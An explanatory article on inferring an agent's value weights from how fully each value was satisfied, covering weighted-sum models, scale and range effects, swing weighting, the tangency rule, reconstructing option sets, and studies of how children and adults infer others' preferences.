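# Inferring an Agent's Value Weights from How Fully Each Value Was Satisfied

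## What weights and satisfaction levels are, and the scales they depend on

People, firms and governments usually want several things and can rarely have all of them in full. To infer such an agent's value weights, an observer looks at how fully the agent's choices satisfied each value and tries to estimate how much the agent cared about each one. Decision analysts, economists and computer scientists all work on versions of this problem.

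An observer can't safely conclude that an agent cared little about a value just because that value came out badly. The outcome depends on the options the agent had as well as on what it wanted, so a value the agent prizes may come out badly when every improvement would require giving up too much of something else. The judgments that a value came out badly and that the agent cared little about it also depend on scales the observer picked, and another scale may reverse either one.

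### The weighted-sum model

A *value* is something an agent cares about and can achieve to a greater or lesser degree, such as pay or free time. Its *satisfaction level* is how far an outcome achieves it, on a stated scale. Take two values and write x1 and x2 for the satisfaction levels an option would bring. The weighted-sum model supposes that the agent picks the option with the largest

w1·x1 + w2·x2

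where w1 and w2 are the *weights*. A weight is how much one unit of a value's satisfaction counts in the choice, relative to one unit of another's. Further values add further terms.

Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe this as the most common model in decision analysis, the practice of helping people and organisations make hard choices. Decision analysts ask a client for weights, then use the model to compute the best option. The observer does the reverse, inferring the weights from the option the agent chose.

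Using the sum means assuming that, for the agent, strength in one value can always make up for weakness in another. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, contrast the sum with a lexicographic rule, under which the chooser rejects every option that falls short of the best on the most important criterion, whatever its other merits. They also warn that the sum can't represent interactions, such as the worth of a holiday depending on the size of the salary.

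Suppose a job seeker counts each day of paid holiday as worth $500 of salary, and has three offers:

- A pays $60,000 with 10 days of holiday.
- B pays $56,000 with 16 days.
- C pays $50,000 with 18 days.

Counting everything in dollars, A comes to $65,000, B to $64,000 and C to $59,000. She takes A, the job with the least holiday.

The three offers make up her *option set*, which is all the outcomes she could have brought about in that situation. All three lie on the *frontier* (often called the Pareto frontier), the set of options in which no value can rise without another falling. A job at $55,000 with 12 days would not be on it, because B offers more money and more days. The *trade-off rate* at a point on the frontier is how much of one value she must give up to gain a unit of another. Moving from A to B would cost her $4,000 for six more days, or about $667 a day, and she would pay only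 $500 a day, so she keeps A.

Her weights determine how much she would pay for a day of holiday, but not what a day costs, which depends on the option set. If B had paid $57,600, the extra days would have cost $400 each and she would have taken B, with exactly the same weights. An observer who notes only that she chose the shortest holiday on offer, and concludes that she is indifferent to holidays, is wrong, because she turned down the extra days over their price.

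Only the ratio between weights affects a choice. Weights of 1 per dollar and 500 per day pick the same job as weights of 2 and 1,000, because doubling both weights doubles every total without changing the order. We therefore can't tell from such choices whether an agent cares a great deal about everything. Analysts usually divide the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1, which means that if one weight goes up, another must come down.

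### Why a weight needs a scale

A day is a much bigger unit than a dollar, so weights of 1 for money and 500 for holidays don't mean that the job seeker cares 500 times as much about holidays as about money. The usual remedy is to rescale each value's satisfaction to run from 0 to 1 over its *range*, the distance between the worst and best levels on the scale in use.

The weight then has to change too. If a value runs from a worst level L up to L + R, its rescaled satisfaction is s = (x − L)/R. Turning that round gives x = L + R·s, and so

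w·x = w·L + (w·R)·s

The term w·L is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. In the remaining term, s has a weight of w·R, the old weight multiplied by the range.

In the example, salary runs from $50,000 to $60,000, a range of 10,000, so its new weight is 1 × 10,000 = 10,000. Holiday runs from 10 to 18 days, a range of 8, so its new weight is 500 × 8 = 4,000. Dividing each new weight by their sum gives 0.71 for salary and 0.29 for holiday, so salary has two and a half times the weight of holiday.

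Suppose a second observer scores holidays from 0 to 40 days but keeps the same salary scale. The holiday weight becomes 500 × 40 = 20,000, and the pair of weights becomes 0.33 for salary and 0.67 for holiday.

| Offer | Holiday satisfaction, scale of 10–18 days | Total, weights 0.71 and 0.29 | Holiday satisfaction, scale of 0–40 days | Total, weights 0.33 and 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $60,000, 10 days | 0 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
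| B: $56,000, 16 days | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| C: $50,000, 18 days | 1 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Both sets of totals put A first and C last. On both scales, A's lead over B is a fifth of B's lead over C, and the two observers would predict the same choice from any set of jobs. Yet they disagree about which value weighs more, even though they are describing the same job seeker. They also disagree about her holiday satisfaction, which is 0 on the first scale, where it looks like total neglect, and 0.25 on the second.

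Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, use apartments to illustrate how weights depend on the range of each scale. In their example, someone values a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as much as a move from 15 miles from work to 5. If the rent cut covers 10 points of a 100-point rent scale and the move covers 50 points of a 100-point distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two changes to count equally. If the distance scale runs only from 15 miles to 5, the move covers all 100 points and rent needs ten times the weight.

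Someone has to choose the ends of each scale, and there are two ways to do it. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) distinguishes a local scale, whose limits come from the options themselves, from a global scale, whose limits the analyst sets independently of the options. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, illustrates the difference with three televisions priced at $5,050, $5,075 and $5,200. On a local scale from 0 to 10, the cheapest scores 10 and the most expensive scores 0. On a global scale from $6,000 (a score of 0) to $4,000 (a score of 10), they score 4.75 and 4, because the $150 difference in price is less than a tenth of the scale's range.

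Local scales are a problem for an observer because their endpoints move whenever the option set changes. A satisfaction of 0 means only that no available option was worse on that value. Weights from one situation can be used in another only after each is multiplied by the ratio of the new range to the old and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt mention a 1977 study of nuclear waste sites in which Otway and Edwards had to recalculate their experts' weights this way, because the experts had often judged them over much wider ranges than the actual sites covered.

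Local weights can mislead badly if read as a measure of how much someone cares about a value. Monat cites an argument that safety matters less in choosing among bridge designs the further they all exceed the safety standard. An engineer choosing among designs that all far exceed it would put a tiny local weight on safety. This wouldn't mean she is indifferent to safety, because the weight reflects only how much was at stake on safety in that choice, which was very little.

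A scale fixed in advance avoids most of this, so it is better for comparing an agent across situations. Someone still has to choose its endpoints, though, and a weight of 0.67 can't be interpreted unless those endpoints are reported with it.

### Do people adjust their weights to the range?

An observer might try asking the agent for its weights instead of inferring them. Decision analysts have asked people for their weights for decades, and some have tested whether the answers behave like weights. If they do, doubling the range of one value while nothing else changes should double the weight on that value relative to the others.

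Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this on psychology students at the University of Southern California. In their first experiment, the students evaluated five apartments and five sites for a liquefied natural gas plant, each described on six attributes. They scored every option from 0 to 100 on each attribute, gave the least important attribute a weight of 10, and set the other weights as multiples of that. The instructions told them to take ranges into account. The experimenters then widened or narrowed the range of one attribute (break-ins per year for the apartments, environmental damage for the gas plant) and asked for all the weights again.

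Twenty students produced usable data, for a total of 40 reweightings, of which one was correct. Just under half moved in the right direction, about what chance would produce, and most of those didn't move far enough. The required changes were fairly small, typically under 20 percent, so careless reassessment might have hidden a genuine response.

The second experiment ruled out that explanation. Students saw three cars with only two attributes, gas mileage and vehicle weight, and learned that the experimenter considered mileage twice as important, with weights of 0.667 and 0.333. They then had to say what the weights should be if every car's mileage doubled, from 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon to 20, 40 and 60. The correct weights are 0.8 and 0.2, because the ratio should rise from 2:1 to 4:1. Of the 34 students who got the plainer wording, 24 answered that nothing should change and five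 gave exactly the right numbers. Another 35 were told that the weights had to change, and only seven of them moved the weights in the right direction, though the experimenters suspected that their wording had confused people.

In the first experiment, the students' faulty weights led to a different best option than the correct weights in only 3 of the 40 cases. This is reassuring for anyone who uses weights to make a choice, but it also means that weights are hard to recover from choices, because quite different weights often lead to the same one.

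Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, later measured how far people fall short of the correct adjustment when attribute ranges change. They compared asking for weights directly as ratios with estimating them by regression. Both methods gave smaller adjustments than the theory requires, but regression was less biased. They also introduced a range sensitivity index, which is 0 when a person leaves the weights unchanged and 1 when the adjustment is exactly right. In the car problem, where 4:1 is correct, someone who moved from 2:1 to 3:1 would score 0.5. Monat's literature review gives von Nitzsch and Weber's index values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

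The wording of the question turns out to matter a good deal. "How important is pay compared with holidays?" mentions no range. *Swing weighting* puts the range into the question, and it goes like this:

1. Imagine an option with the worst level of everything. For the job seeker that is $50,000 and 10 days.
2. Choose the one value to raise from its worst level to its best. She picks salary, and that swing gets 100 points.
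3. Rate each other swing against it. Going from 10 to 18 days is worth $4,000 to her and the salary swing is worth $10,000, so holiday gets 40.
4. Divide by the total. The weights are 0.71 and 0.29, as before.

If the holiday scale ran from 0 to 40 days, she would pick holiday first and, if she answered consistently, give it a weight of 0.67 and salary a weight of 0.33. In *trade-off weighting*, a similar method, the analyst asks her to shrink one swing until it matters exactly as much as the other. She would answer that a $4,000 rise matters as much as the eight days.

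Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared the three methods in two experiments. As Baron (2000) describes in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, the set-up used job offers with starting salaries between $25,000 and $35,000 and a range of vacation days that was either 10 to 20 or twice as wide, 5 to 25. Doubling the vacation range left the direct importance ratings almost unchanged. Swing and trade-off weights both rose, but by less than they should have. In Monat's tabulation, the index was 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer's explanation was that a method does better the more it forces people to compare amounts of one attribute with amounts of another. However, trade-off judgments had their own bias, giving the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods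 did.

This evidence is old and comes mostly from laboratories. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert found in their literature review that most research on biases in this field dated from 15 to 30 years earlier. But the studies mostly agree, and the plain reading is that a direct statement of importance is not a weight in the model's sense. It may still mean something. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have a plausible range in mind for each attribute and judge importance over that range, so a change in the available options seems irrelevant to them. Morton and Fasolo, by contrast, call direct questions about importance meaningless and decline to answer them.

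Monat would instead keep the importance ratings and change the scales. Local scales with unadjusted weights can mislead. Suppose three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and a buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price. On a local scale the cheapest car, a Cavalier, gets the top score for price and wins, although it is worst or joint worst on mileage, performance and style. If the buyer's 0.7 referred to an $8,000 spread of prices, the weight for a $200 spread should have been about 0.18. A buyer who made 62 percent of that adjustment would still choose the Cavalier, by 5.07 points to 4.94.

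Monat then tested the remedy on 42 students and staff, using three similar cars priced $100 apart. With importance ratings and global scales, the middle-priced car scored higher than the cheapest for everyone. With swing weights and local scales, the cheapest scored higher for six people, and people whose results differed between the two methods had typically given far too much weight to a $200 price swing. This is decent evidence that swing questions are hard to answer. It's weaker evidence for importance ratings in general, because Monat designed the test around the case where local scales do worst and decided in advance which ranking was correct. Von Nitzsch and Weber had also tried weights based on people's own "intuitive" ranges and found them no better, although Monat objects that they never asked people for the ends of their global scales.

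Combining swing weights with a global scale does not correct for the range twice, although Monat also worries that it would. The algebra above shows that a wider scale shrinks the differences between scores and raises the weight by the same factor, so the two effects cancel.

Swing weights assume that a person would exchange one thing for another at a fixed rate. Baron's experiment casts some doubt on that. He asked 53 people how much more they would pay for a CD player or a television to save travel time. Cutting the trip from an hour and a half to 30 minutes was worth about $16 an hour when the purchase was a $90 CD player, and about $29 an hour when it was a $270 television. People seem to judge a saving partly as a proportion of the price, so even a weight in dollars per hour, which uses no normalised scale, may hold only for purchases at roughly that price.

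### Low weight or fast-diminishing returns

Everything so far has assumed that each day of holiday is worth as much as the last. Usually it isn't, and decision analysts deal with this by passing each level through a value function before weighting it, so that the agent maximises

w1·v1(x1) + w2·v2(x2)

Parnell and Trainor describe v as capturing the returns to scale within one value, and w as capturing the trade-off between values. A small change in x1 alters the total in proportion to w1 times the slope of v1 at that point, so an observer who sees only choices among options that lie close together can infer only this product. A low weight with a steep slope and a high weight with a shallow one can have the same product.

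Suppose two job seekers each have about 20 days of holiday. The first would give up $200 for another day, however many days she already has. The second values a total of d days at 4,000·ln(d) dollars, so an extra day is worth roughly 4,000/d dollars to him, or $200 at 20 days. If they are offered jobs with 19, 20 or 21 days, they will make almost exactly the same choices, and both will seem not to care much about holidays.

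Their weights still differ. Going from 5 days of holiday to 25 is worth $4,000 to the first and about $6,400 to the second. With a salary range of $10,000, their holiday weights are therefore 0.29 and 0.39. The second cares more about holidays over that range but already has most of what she wanted.

Analysts who ask for weights meet the same difficulty. Baron points out that trade-off answers yield weights only after someone has measured or assumed a utility function for each dimension. Over a narrow range, a straight line approximates that function fairly well, but the resulting weight holds only within that range. The two job seekers differ when an offer is far from 20 days of holiday. With five days, the first would still pay $200 for a sixth, while the second would pay about $730.

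## Working out what the agent could have had

Once the scales are fixed, an observer can measure how fully each value was satisfied, but still needs to know which options the agent had to infer the agent's weights.

### How satisfaction and weight come apart

Suppose a town council cares about clean air and cheap transport. It scores each plan from 0 to 100 on both, using scales fixed in advance, and weights clean air at 0.7 and cheap transport at 0.3. It always picks the plan with the largest weighted sum. Its weights stay the same throughout what follows.

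The town may lie in a valley that traps smoke from elsewhere, so that no plan can do much for the air. Say the available plans score (30, 90), (25, 95) and (35, 60), where the first number is for clean air and the second is for cheap transport. Their weighted totals are 48, 46 and 42.5, so the council picks (30, 90), and clean air, which it cares about more, ends up a third as satisfied as cheap transport. Clean air falls 70 points short of a perfect score, but no plan could have gained 65 of those points. The council turned down only the other five, which would have meant losing 30 points on cheap transport.

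A value can also do badly without such a ceiling, because improving it means giving up too much of another value. Suppose the plans are (60, 100), (80, 50) and (100, 0). Perfectly clean air is possible, but each extra point of it means losing 2.5 points of transport. With these weights the council will give up at most 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so it stops at (60, 100), just as the job seeker passed up extra holiday that required giving up more than she was willing to. If each point of air meant losing only 2 points of transport, the council would choose 100 for air.

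Steep trade-offs of this kind are common near the top of a scale. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp note in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* that frontiers often have extremely steep or flat regions, where a small gain in one objective requires a large loss in another. These regions often lie close to the point where one objective is at its best. So we should expect agents to stop short of the maximum even on values they weight heavily.

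If an agent gives up a lot for something, that is good evidence that it cares about it. Even infants seem to reason this way. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* cites work by Liu and colleagues in which 10-month-olds inferred how much an agent valued a goal from the effort it would make to reach it, such as how steep a hill it would climb. But an agent that refuses to give up a lot may still care a good deal, as the council does.

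The opposite mistake is to infer a high weight from a high level. Suppose the national government already pays for the town's buses, and the plans are (40, 100) and (55, 100). The council picks (55, 100), and would do so whether its weight on transport were 0.9, 0.3 or zero. Both plans give transport a perfect score, so an observer learns nothing from that score about how much the council cares about transport.

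Sometimes two values rise together. If new electric buses are both cleaner and cheaper to run, the plans might score (20, 30), (50, 60) and (80, 90). Any council that cares at all about both values picks (80, 90), which is the only point on the frontier. The high scores show that the council cares about at least one of the values, but not how it would trade one for the other. Boyd and Lall write in *Multi-objective least-squares* that objectives are "usually" competing, and an observer can learn relative weights only from choices where they compete.

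### The tangency rule

When the options form a smooth curve instead of a short list, there is an exact relation between the weights and the chosen point. Write u for the satisfaction of clean air and v for that of cheap transport, and suppose that the frontier is a curve v = f(u), which falls as u rises. The council chooses u to maximise

w_u·u + w_v·f(u)

At the best point a tiny change in u can't raise this total, so its derivative there is zero:

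w_u + w_v·f′(u) = 0, and therefore w_u/w_v = −f′(u)

The right-hand side, −f′(u), is the trade-off rate, so the ratio of the weights equals this rate at the chosen point. If improving the air meant giving up less than this rate implies, the council would improve it further, and if it meant giving up more, the council would improve it less.

On a graph, all the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The agent chooses the point where the highest such line that reaches the option set just touches the frontier, hence the term "tangency". The manual for *Optimization Toolbox*, a software package for engineers, gives the same construction for objectives that are minimised, and warns that the weights need not correspond directly to the objectives' relative importance.

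The rule applies only if the frontier bulges outward, since on a curve that bends inward the point with zero derivative gives the lowest total nearby instead of the highest. The chosen point must also lie between the ends of the curve, because at an end the agent may want more of a value than it can get.

The rule depends on the slope of the frontier, not on the satisfaction levels. On the frontier v = 1 − u⁴, with both values running from 0 to 1, the slope is −4u³, so the rule becomes w_u/w_v = 4u³. If the weight on u is 1.4 times the weight on v, then u³ = 0.35. This gives u ≈ 0.70 and v ≈ 0.75, so u is less fully satisfied even though it has the larger weight.

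| Weight on u divided by weight on v | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 1.52 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Because of the frontier's shape, an agent satisfies u and v equally only when its weight on u is about 1.52 times its weight on v. Raising u from 0 to 0.5 lowers v by only 0.06, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers v by 0.34, so nearly every agent raises u to at least 0.5 and few raise it to 1. If an agent's weight on u is 1.4 times its weight on v, an observer who took the ratio of the levels as the ratio of the weights would get 0.94 and wrongly conclude that the agent cared slightly more about v.

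An observer who knows the frontier can do much better, since 4 × 0.705³ recovers the weight ratio of 1.4. But the frontier is hard to know, because its slope depends on the options just to either side of the chosen one, which the agent passed over and which may have left no trace. The formula also cubes u, so overestimating u by 5 percent overestimates the ratio by about 16 percent.

### When outcomes do reveal weights

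For some combinations of preferences and options, an observer can use a shortcut. The best known comes from economics. Suppose a foundation has a budget of 100 to spend on wells, which cost 10 each, and bed nets, which cost 1 each. If x1 is the number of wells and x2 the number of nets, it maximises

w1·log x1 + w2·log x2, subject to 10·x1 + 1·x2 = 100

The logarithm builds in diminishing returns, with each doubling of the number of wells worth as much as the last. The slope of log x is 1/x, so one more well adds about w1/x1 to the total. A unit of money buys 1/p1 of a well, where p1 is the price, so the last unit of money spent on wells adds w1/(p1·x1). The last unit spent on nets adds w2/(p2·x2). If one of these were larger, the foundation could do better by moving money towards it, so at the best allocation they are equal:

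w1/(p1·x1) = w2/(p2·x2)

The denominators are the amounts spent on each value. Spending is therefore proportional to weight, and if the weights add up to 1, each value's share of the budget equals its weight.

With weights of 0.8 on wells and 0.2 on nets, the foundation spends 80 on wells and 20 on nets, which buys 8 wells and 20 nets. An observer who looks at the spending gets the weights exactly right, while one who counts the wells and nets would guess that the foundation cares more about nets. Taking logarithms of the amounts doesn't help, since log 8 is about 2.1 and log 20 is about 3.0. If wells cost 5 instead of 10, the foundation would build 16 wells and still split its spending 80 to 20.

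These weights also don't depend on the unit of measurement. Counting wells in dozens, for example, changes log x1 by a constant, which doesn't affect any comparison.

All this depends on returns being logarithmic. When the price of wells rises, the foundation buys fewer of them, but the fall in quantity exactly offsets the rise in price only if returns are logarithmic. In the table, the weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, the prices at 10 and 1, and the budget at 100, while the rate at which returns diminish varies.

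| What each weight multiplies | Share spent on wells | Wells | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (no diminishing returns) | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| √x | 62% | 6.2 | 38.5 |
| log x | 80% | 8 | 20 |
| −1/x (returns diminish very fast) | 86% | 8.6 | 13.7 |

With no diminishing returns, the foundation spends everything on whichever value gains the most per unit of money. A well adds 0.8 at a price of 10 and a net adds 0.2 at a price of 1, so the foundation buys only nets, even though wells have four times the weight. The weights multiply different functions in each row, so a weight of 0.8 in one row doesn't represent the same attitude as 0.8 in another. This is a problem for the observer too, who can't tell from a single set of accounts which row the foundation belongs in. Budget shares are a good guide to weights only if there is independent reason to think returns are close to logarithmic, such as shares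 that stay constant when prices change.

Another shortcut works for any option set that is symmetric, meaning that if (a, b) is available then so is (b, a). An example is a donor dividing a fixed sum between two causes that turn money into results equally well. Suppose the donor gives the first cause the larger weight and yet picks an option (a, b) in which it comes out lower, so that a is less than b. Swapping the two levels would change the total by

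(w1·b + w2·a) − (w1·a + w2·b) = (w1 − w2)(b − a)

Both brackets are positive, so the swapped option would have been better, and the donor would have picked it instead. So on a symmetric frontier, if one value is satisfied more fully than another, its weight is at least as large. The argument requires both values to have the same range, because stretching one scale destroys the symmetry, but it doesn't require a smooth curve.

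This method usually recovers only the order of the weights, not their sizes. For example, an agent whose weight on u is twice its weight on v picks (1, 0) on the straight frontier u + v = 1, about (0.89, 0.45) on the quarter circle u² + v² = 1, and about (0.92, 0.73) on the squarer curve u⁴ + v⁴ = 1. The ratio of the levels equals the ratio of the weights only on the quarter circle.

Real option sets are seldom symmetric, and an observer who assumes symmetry without checking is back to reading weights straight from outcomes.

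### Reconstructing the option set

An observer starts with every option that seems to have been open to the agent, including doing nothing, and scores each one on the same scales as the outcome. Boyd and Lall plot the pair of scores for every possible decision and shade the region that some decision can reach. The edge of that region is the frontier. The difficult part is deciding which options to include.

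The job seeker in the earlier example took $60,000 with 10 days of holiday. Suppose another employer offered $60,000 with 15 days, but only to people with a licence she lacks. If the observer wrongly counts that job among her options, she seems to have turned down five extra days of holiday at the same salary, which no positive weight on holidays can explain. The same happens if she was eligible for the job but never saw the offer because it went to her junk mail. Options she could not take or did not know about had no influence on her choice, so the observer has to leave them out when inferring her weights.

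Some exclusions are less clear. If she could have had a better-paid job by lying about her qualifications but refused to, that job was available and she rejected it. The observer should keep it in the set and add honesty to the list of values. Ignorance can also be partly chosen. Someone who never looks at jobs outside her city may not know what they pay, but her decision not to look may reflect how much she wants to stay.

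More generally, agents help determine which options they have. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, point out that standard methods of learning preferences overlook this. An online shop's recommender system, for instance, often uses information about a customer to pick the products she sees. If it shows a keen hiker only sturdy boots, her choice among them will depend on price or colour, and an observer who looks only at that choice will see no sign that she cares about sturdiness. Likewise, a job seeker who applied only for well-paid jobs had already shown how much she cares about pay when the first offer arrived.

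*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies how much damage a wrong option set does when robots learn what people want by watching them. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she doesn't notice the cheaper, fuller packet in a dull wrapper. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

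They then ran simulations on small grids containing patches of lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of routes. A simulated robot then inferred the person's weights on avoiding lava and saving time, assuming the person had chosen from a different set. They measured regret, the reward lost by acting on this inference instead of an inference based on the true set. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

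The median regret was zero for every type of error, so a wrong option set often made no difference to what the robot did. But the mean regret varied a lot. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all the person's real routes plus a better one that she didn't have, as with the peanuts. It rose to 2.06, with a worst case of 24.7, when the set included a better route that she didn't have and also left out some of her real ones.

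The worst cases are those in which the agent picks the best of several poor options and the observer doesn't know how poor they were. Suppose a job seeker has two offers, $50,000 with 10 days of holiday and $48,000 with 8 days, and takes the first. An observer who doesn't know about the offer she rejected, and thinks she could have had $55,000 with 12 days or $60,000 with 15, believes she took the worst job available. The observer would naturally infer that she dislikes both money and holidays, which is the opposite of the truth. In one of the simulations, a robot made the same mistake and inferred that the person wanted long routes with a lot of lava.

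Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, because it is more likely to contain something worse than what the agent chose. This seems a sensible protection against a complete reversal, but it makes the peanuts mistake more likely. Their evidence also comes from toy environments with mostly random option sets. In the one test where the simulated person had a realistic bias (considering only routes that end at the goal), the robot's larger set led to a very poor inference, with a regret of 0.67.

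An observer can find some mistakes in a reconstructed list of options by watching what the agent chooses. If the agent takes an option that the observer thought impossible, the list is wrong. If it takes an option that is worse on every value than another on the list, then most likely the better option wasn't available or the agent didn't know about it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman include false beliefs among the common reasons people don't choose what is best for them. If the agent is a person, the observer can also ask what else she considered.

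### Do people allow for the options when they judge others?

People infer each other's preferences from choices, and small children take the alternatives into account to some extent. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) models an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one type, such as red discs, from a box. The children then chose which of three toys the squirrel liked. They did the task twice, with different toys. When the box had held only the type the squirrel took, they picked that toy 0.96 times out of two on average. They picked it 1.29 times when that type made up half the box, and 1.67 times when it made up only 18 percent.

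If every toy in the box is the same, the squirrel should reveal no preference by taking five of them. The children still picked that toy somewhat more often than the 0.67 expected by chance, though the difference was not statistically significant. Lucas and colleagues found that their model fitted better once they added the unseen option of taking nothing. On that reading, the children considered more options than the experimenters had in mind.

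Jern, Lucas and Kemp ran the most detailed test with adults in *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning* (2011). They gave 43 students 47 cards. Each card showed the bags of candy someone could have had and the bag that person took, which always contained a target candy, X. The students sorted the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. Another 42 students did the same with electric shocks in place of candies, judging how well the person tolerated shock X.

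The researchers compared the rankings with a model that works backwards from choices. It assumes that a bag's total utility is the sum of the utilities of its candies, and that the chance of choosing a bag is proportional to the exponential of its total, so people usually but not always take the best one. Bayes' rule then turns the observed choice into an estimate of the utilities:

p(utilities | choice) ∝ p(choice | utilities) × p(utilities)

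*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives a small worked example with bags of candy. A bag's utility is a weighted sum in which each candy's weight is its utility and its satisfaction level is 1 if it is in the bag and 0 if it is not. Each candy's utility is either 1, with probability 0.6, or 2, with probability 0.4, so the average before any choice is 1.40.

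| Bag taken | Bags turned down | Estimated utility of X |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A, or B | 1.56 |

When every bag contains X, the estimate doesn't change, just as we learned nothing about transport from the council's choice when every plan scored 100 for it. Choosing a bag with X and A over a bag with only B is weak evidence that the person likes X, since most people would rather have two candies than one. The estimate is highest when the person chose a bag with only X over two bags that each held one other candy.

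The students' judgments followed the model closely. For candies, its ranking differed from their average ranking by only 2.3 places out of 47, and the rank correlation was 0.98. A rival model based only on how surprising each choice was differed by 7.0 places, and another based only on how likely the choice would be if X were the person's favourite differed by 17.8. The students ranked the choice of X alone over a bag of four other candies at the top, and choices with only one bag on offer at the bottom. They departed from the model mainly by ranking choices in which X was in every bag slightly above those with only one bag, although both should count for equally little.

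The fit was weaker for shocks, with a correlation of 0.90, and the students also agreed less with each other. In the 2017 analysis, a rule based on a single feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks taken, predicted the rankings of 21 of the 39 students better than the model did. People may find it harder to reason about choices between bad things.

The 2017 paper reports the same card-sorting task with the same numbers of students, so it doesn't independently confirm those results. It does add two online experiments. In one, 160 participants judged that someone who took X alone over two other single candies liked X more than someone who took X and A over two other pairs did. Earlier theories had no clear prediction for that comparison, because the second person took more candies but also turned down more. In the other, 30 people treated repeated identical choices as stronger evidence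 than a single one. They wouldn't have done so if they assumed that people always choose what they like best, because the repeats would then add no evidence.

These results suggest that people are good at allowing for the options, but a much larger set of studies suggests the opposite. In six preregistered experiments with 10,092 American adults, Hu, Moon and VanEpps (2026), in *Choice Set Size Neglect in Predicting Others' Preferences*, found that people consistently underestimate how much the number of options matters. In the first experiment, as described by Chicago Booth, the business school where Hu works, participants either chose a side dish from a menu of two or six or saw someone else choose, then rated how much the chooser would like it. People choosing for themselves gave their dish higher ratings when they had picked it from six, but people judging someone else made much less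 allowance for the size of the menu.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the tasks differ in how visible the options are. The students who sorted cards had 47 option sets in front of them and could hardly avoid comparing them, whereas most participants in the menu studies saw one choice from one menu. When Hu and her colleagues had people consider several menu sizes at once, or recall the number of options before answering, the error shrank. People seem able to make the correction but often don't think of it. In daily life, we observe most choices one at a time, without seeing the alternatives.

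## Finding which weights fit a single choice

An observer who has fixed the scales and listed the options can work out which weights would have made the agent's choice the best one. These are the *consistent weights*. A single choice is usually consistent with a range of weights.

Suppose a farmer has four plans for her land, each scored from 0 to 100 for harvest and then for wildlife:

- P (90, 10)
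- Q (70, 50)
- R (40, 70)
- S (10, 80)

She picks Q. Write w for her weight on harvest and 1 − w for her weight on wildlife.

### A bound from each rejected plan

If she maximises a weighted sum, Q's total is at least as large as the total of every plan she turned down. For P this means

70w + 50(1 − w) ≥ 90w + 10(1 − w)

Choosing Q over P loses 20 points of harvest and gains 40 of wildlife, so the condition simplifies to 40(1 − w) ≥ 20w, or w ≤ 0.67. If the weight on harvest had been higher than that, she would have chosen P.

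Choosing Q over R gains 30 points of harvest and loses 20 of wildlife, so 30w ≥ 20(1 − w), which gives w ≥ 0.40. Choosing Q over S gains 60 and loses 30, which gives w ≥ 0.33. This second bound doesn't narrow the range, because the comparison with R already requires w to be at least 0.40.

Her weight on harvest is therefore between 0.40 and 0.67, so her choice doesn't show whether she gives more weight to harvest or to wildlife. She would have chosen Q even with a weight of 0.45 on harvest and 0.55 on wildlife, although Q scores 70 for harvest and 50 for wildlife.

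The same comparisons give a range for each of the other plans.

| Plan chosen | Weight on harvest | Which value weighs more? |
|---|---|---|
| P (90, 10) | 0.67 to 1 | Harvest |
| Q (70, 50) | 0.40 to 0.67 | Could be either |
| R (40, 70) | 0.25 to 0.40 | Wildlife |
| S (10, 80) | 0 to 0.25 | Wildlife |

The ranges meet at the weights where two plans tie. At 0.40, for example, Q and R both total 58. Bachtler (2026) proves in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* that this pattern holds for any number of values, under mild conditions. The ranges together cover every possible set of weights, and if two sets of weights both fit a given option, so does any mixture of them.

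The width of a range depends on the plans next to the chosen one. If P had scored 30 for wildlife instead of 10, choosing Q would have implied a harvest weight of at most 0.50. Choices from other menus can therefore narrow the range.

With three values, the possible weights fill a triangle instead of a line. Suppose an agent picks (50, 50, 50) over (80, 20, 20), (20, 80, 20) and (20, 20, 80). The first rejected option has a total of 80·w1 + 20·(w2 + w3), which equals 20 + 60·w1 because the weights add up to 1. This can't exceed the chosen option's total of 50, so w1 is at most 0.5. The other two comparisons put the same limit on w2 and w3. The observer learns only that no value has more than half the total weight, which leaves a quarter of the triangle.

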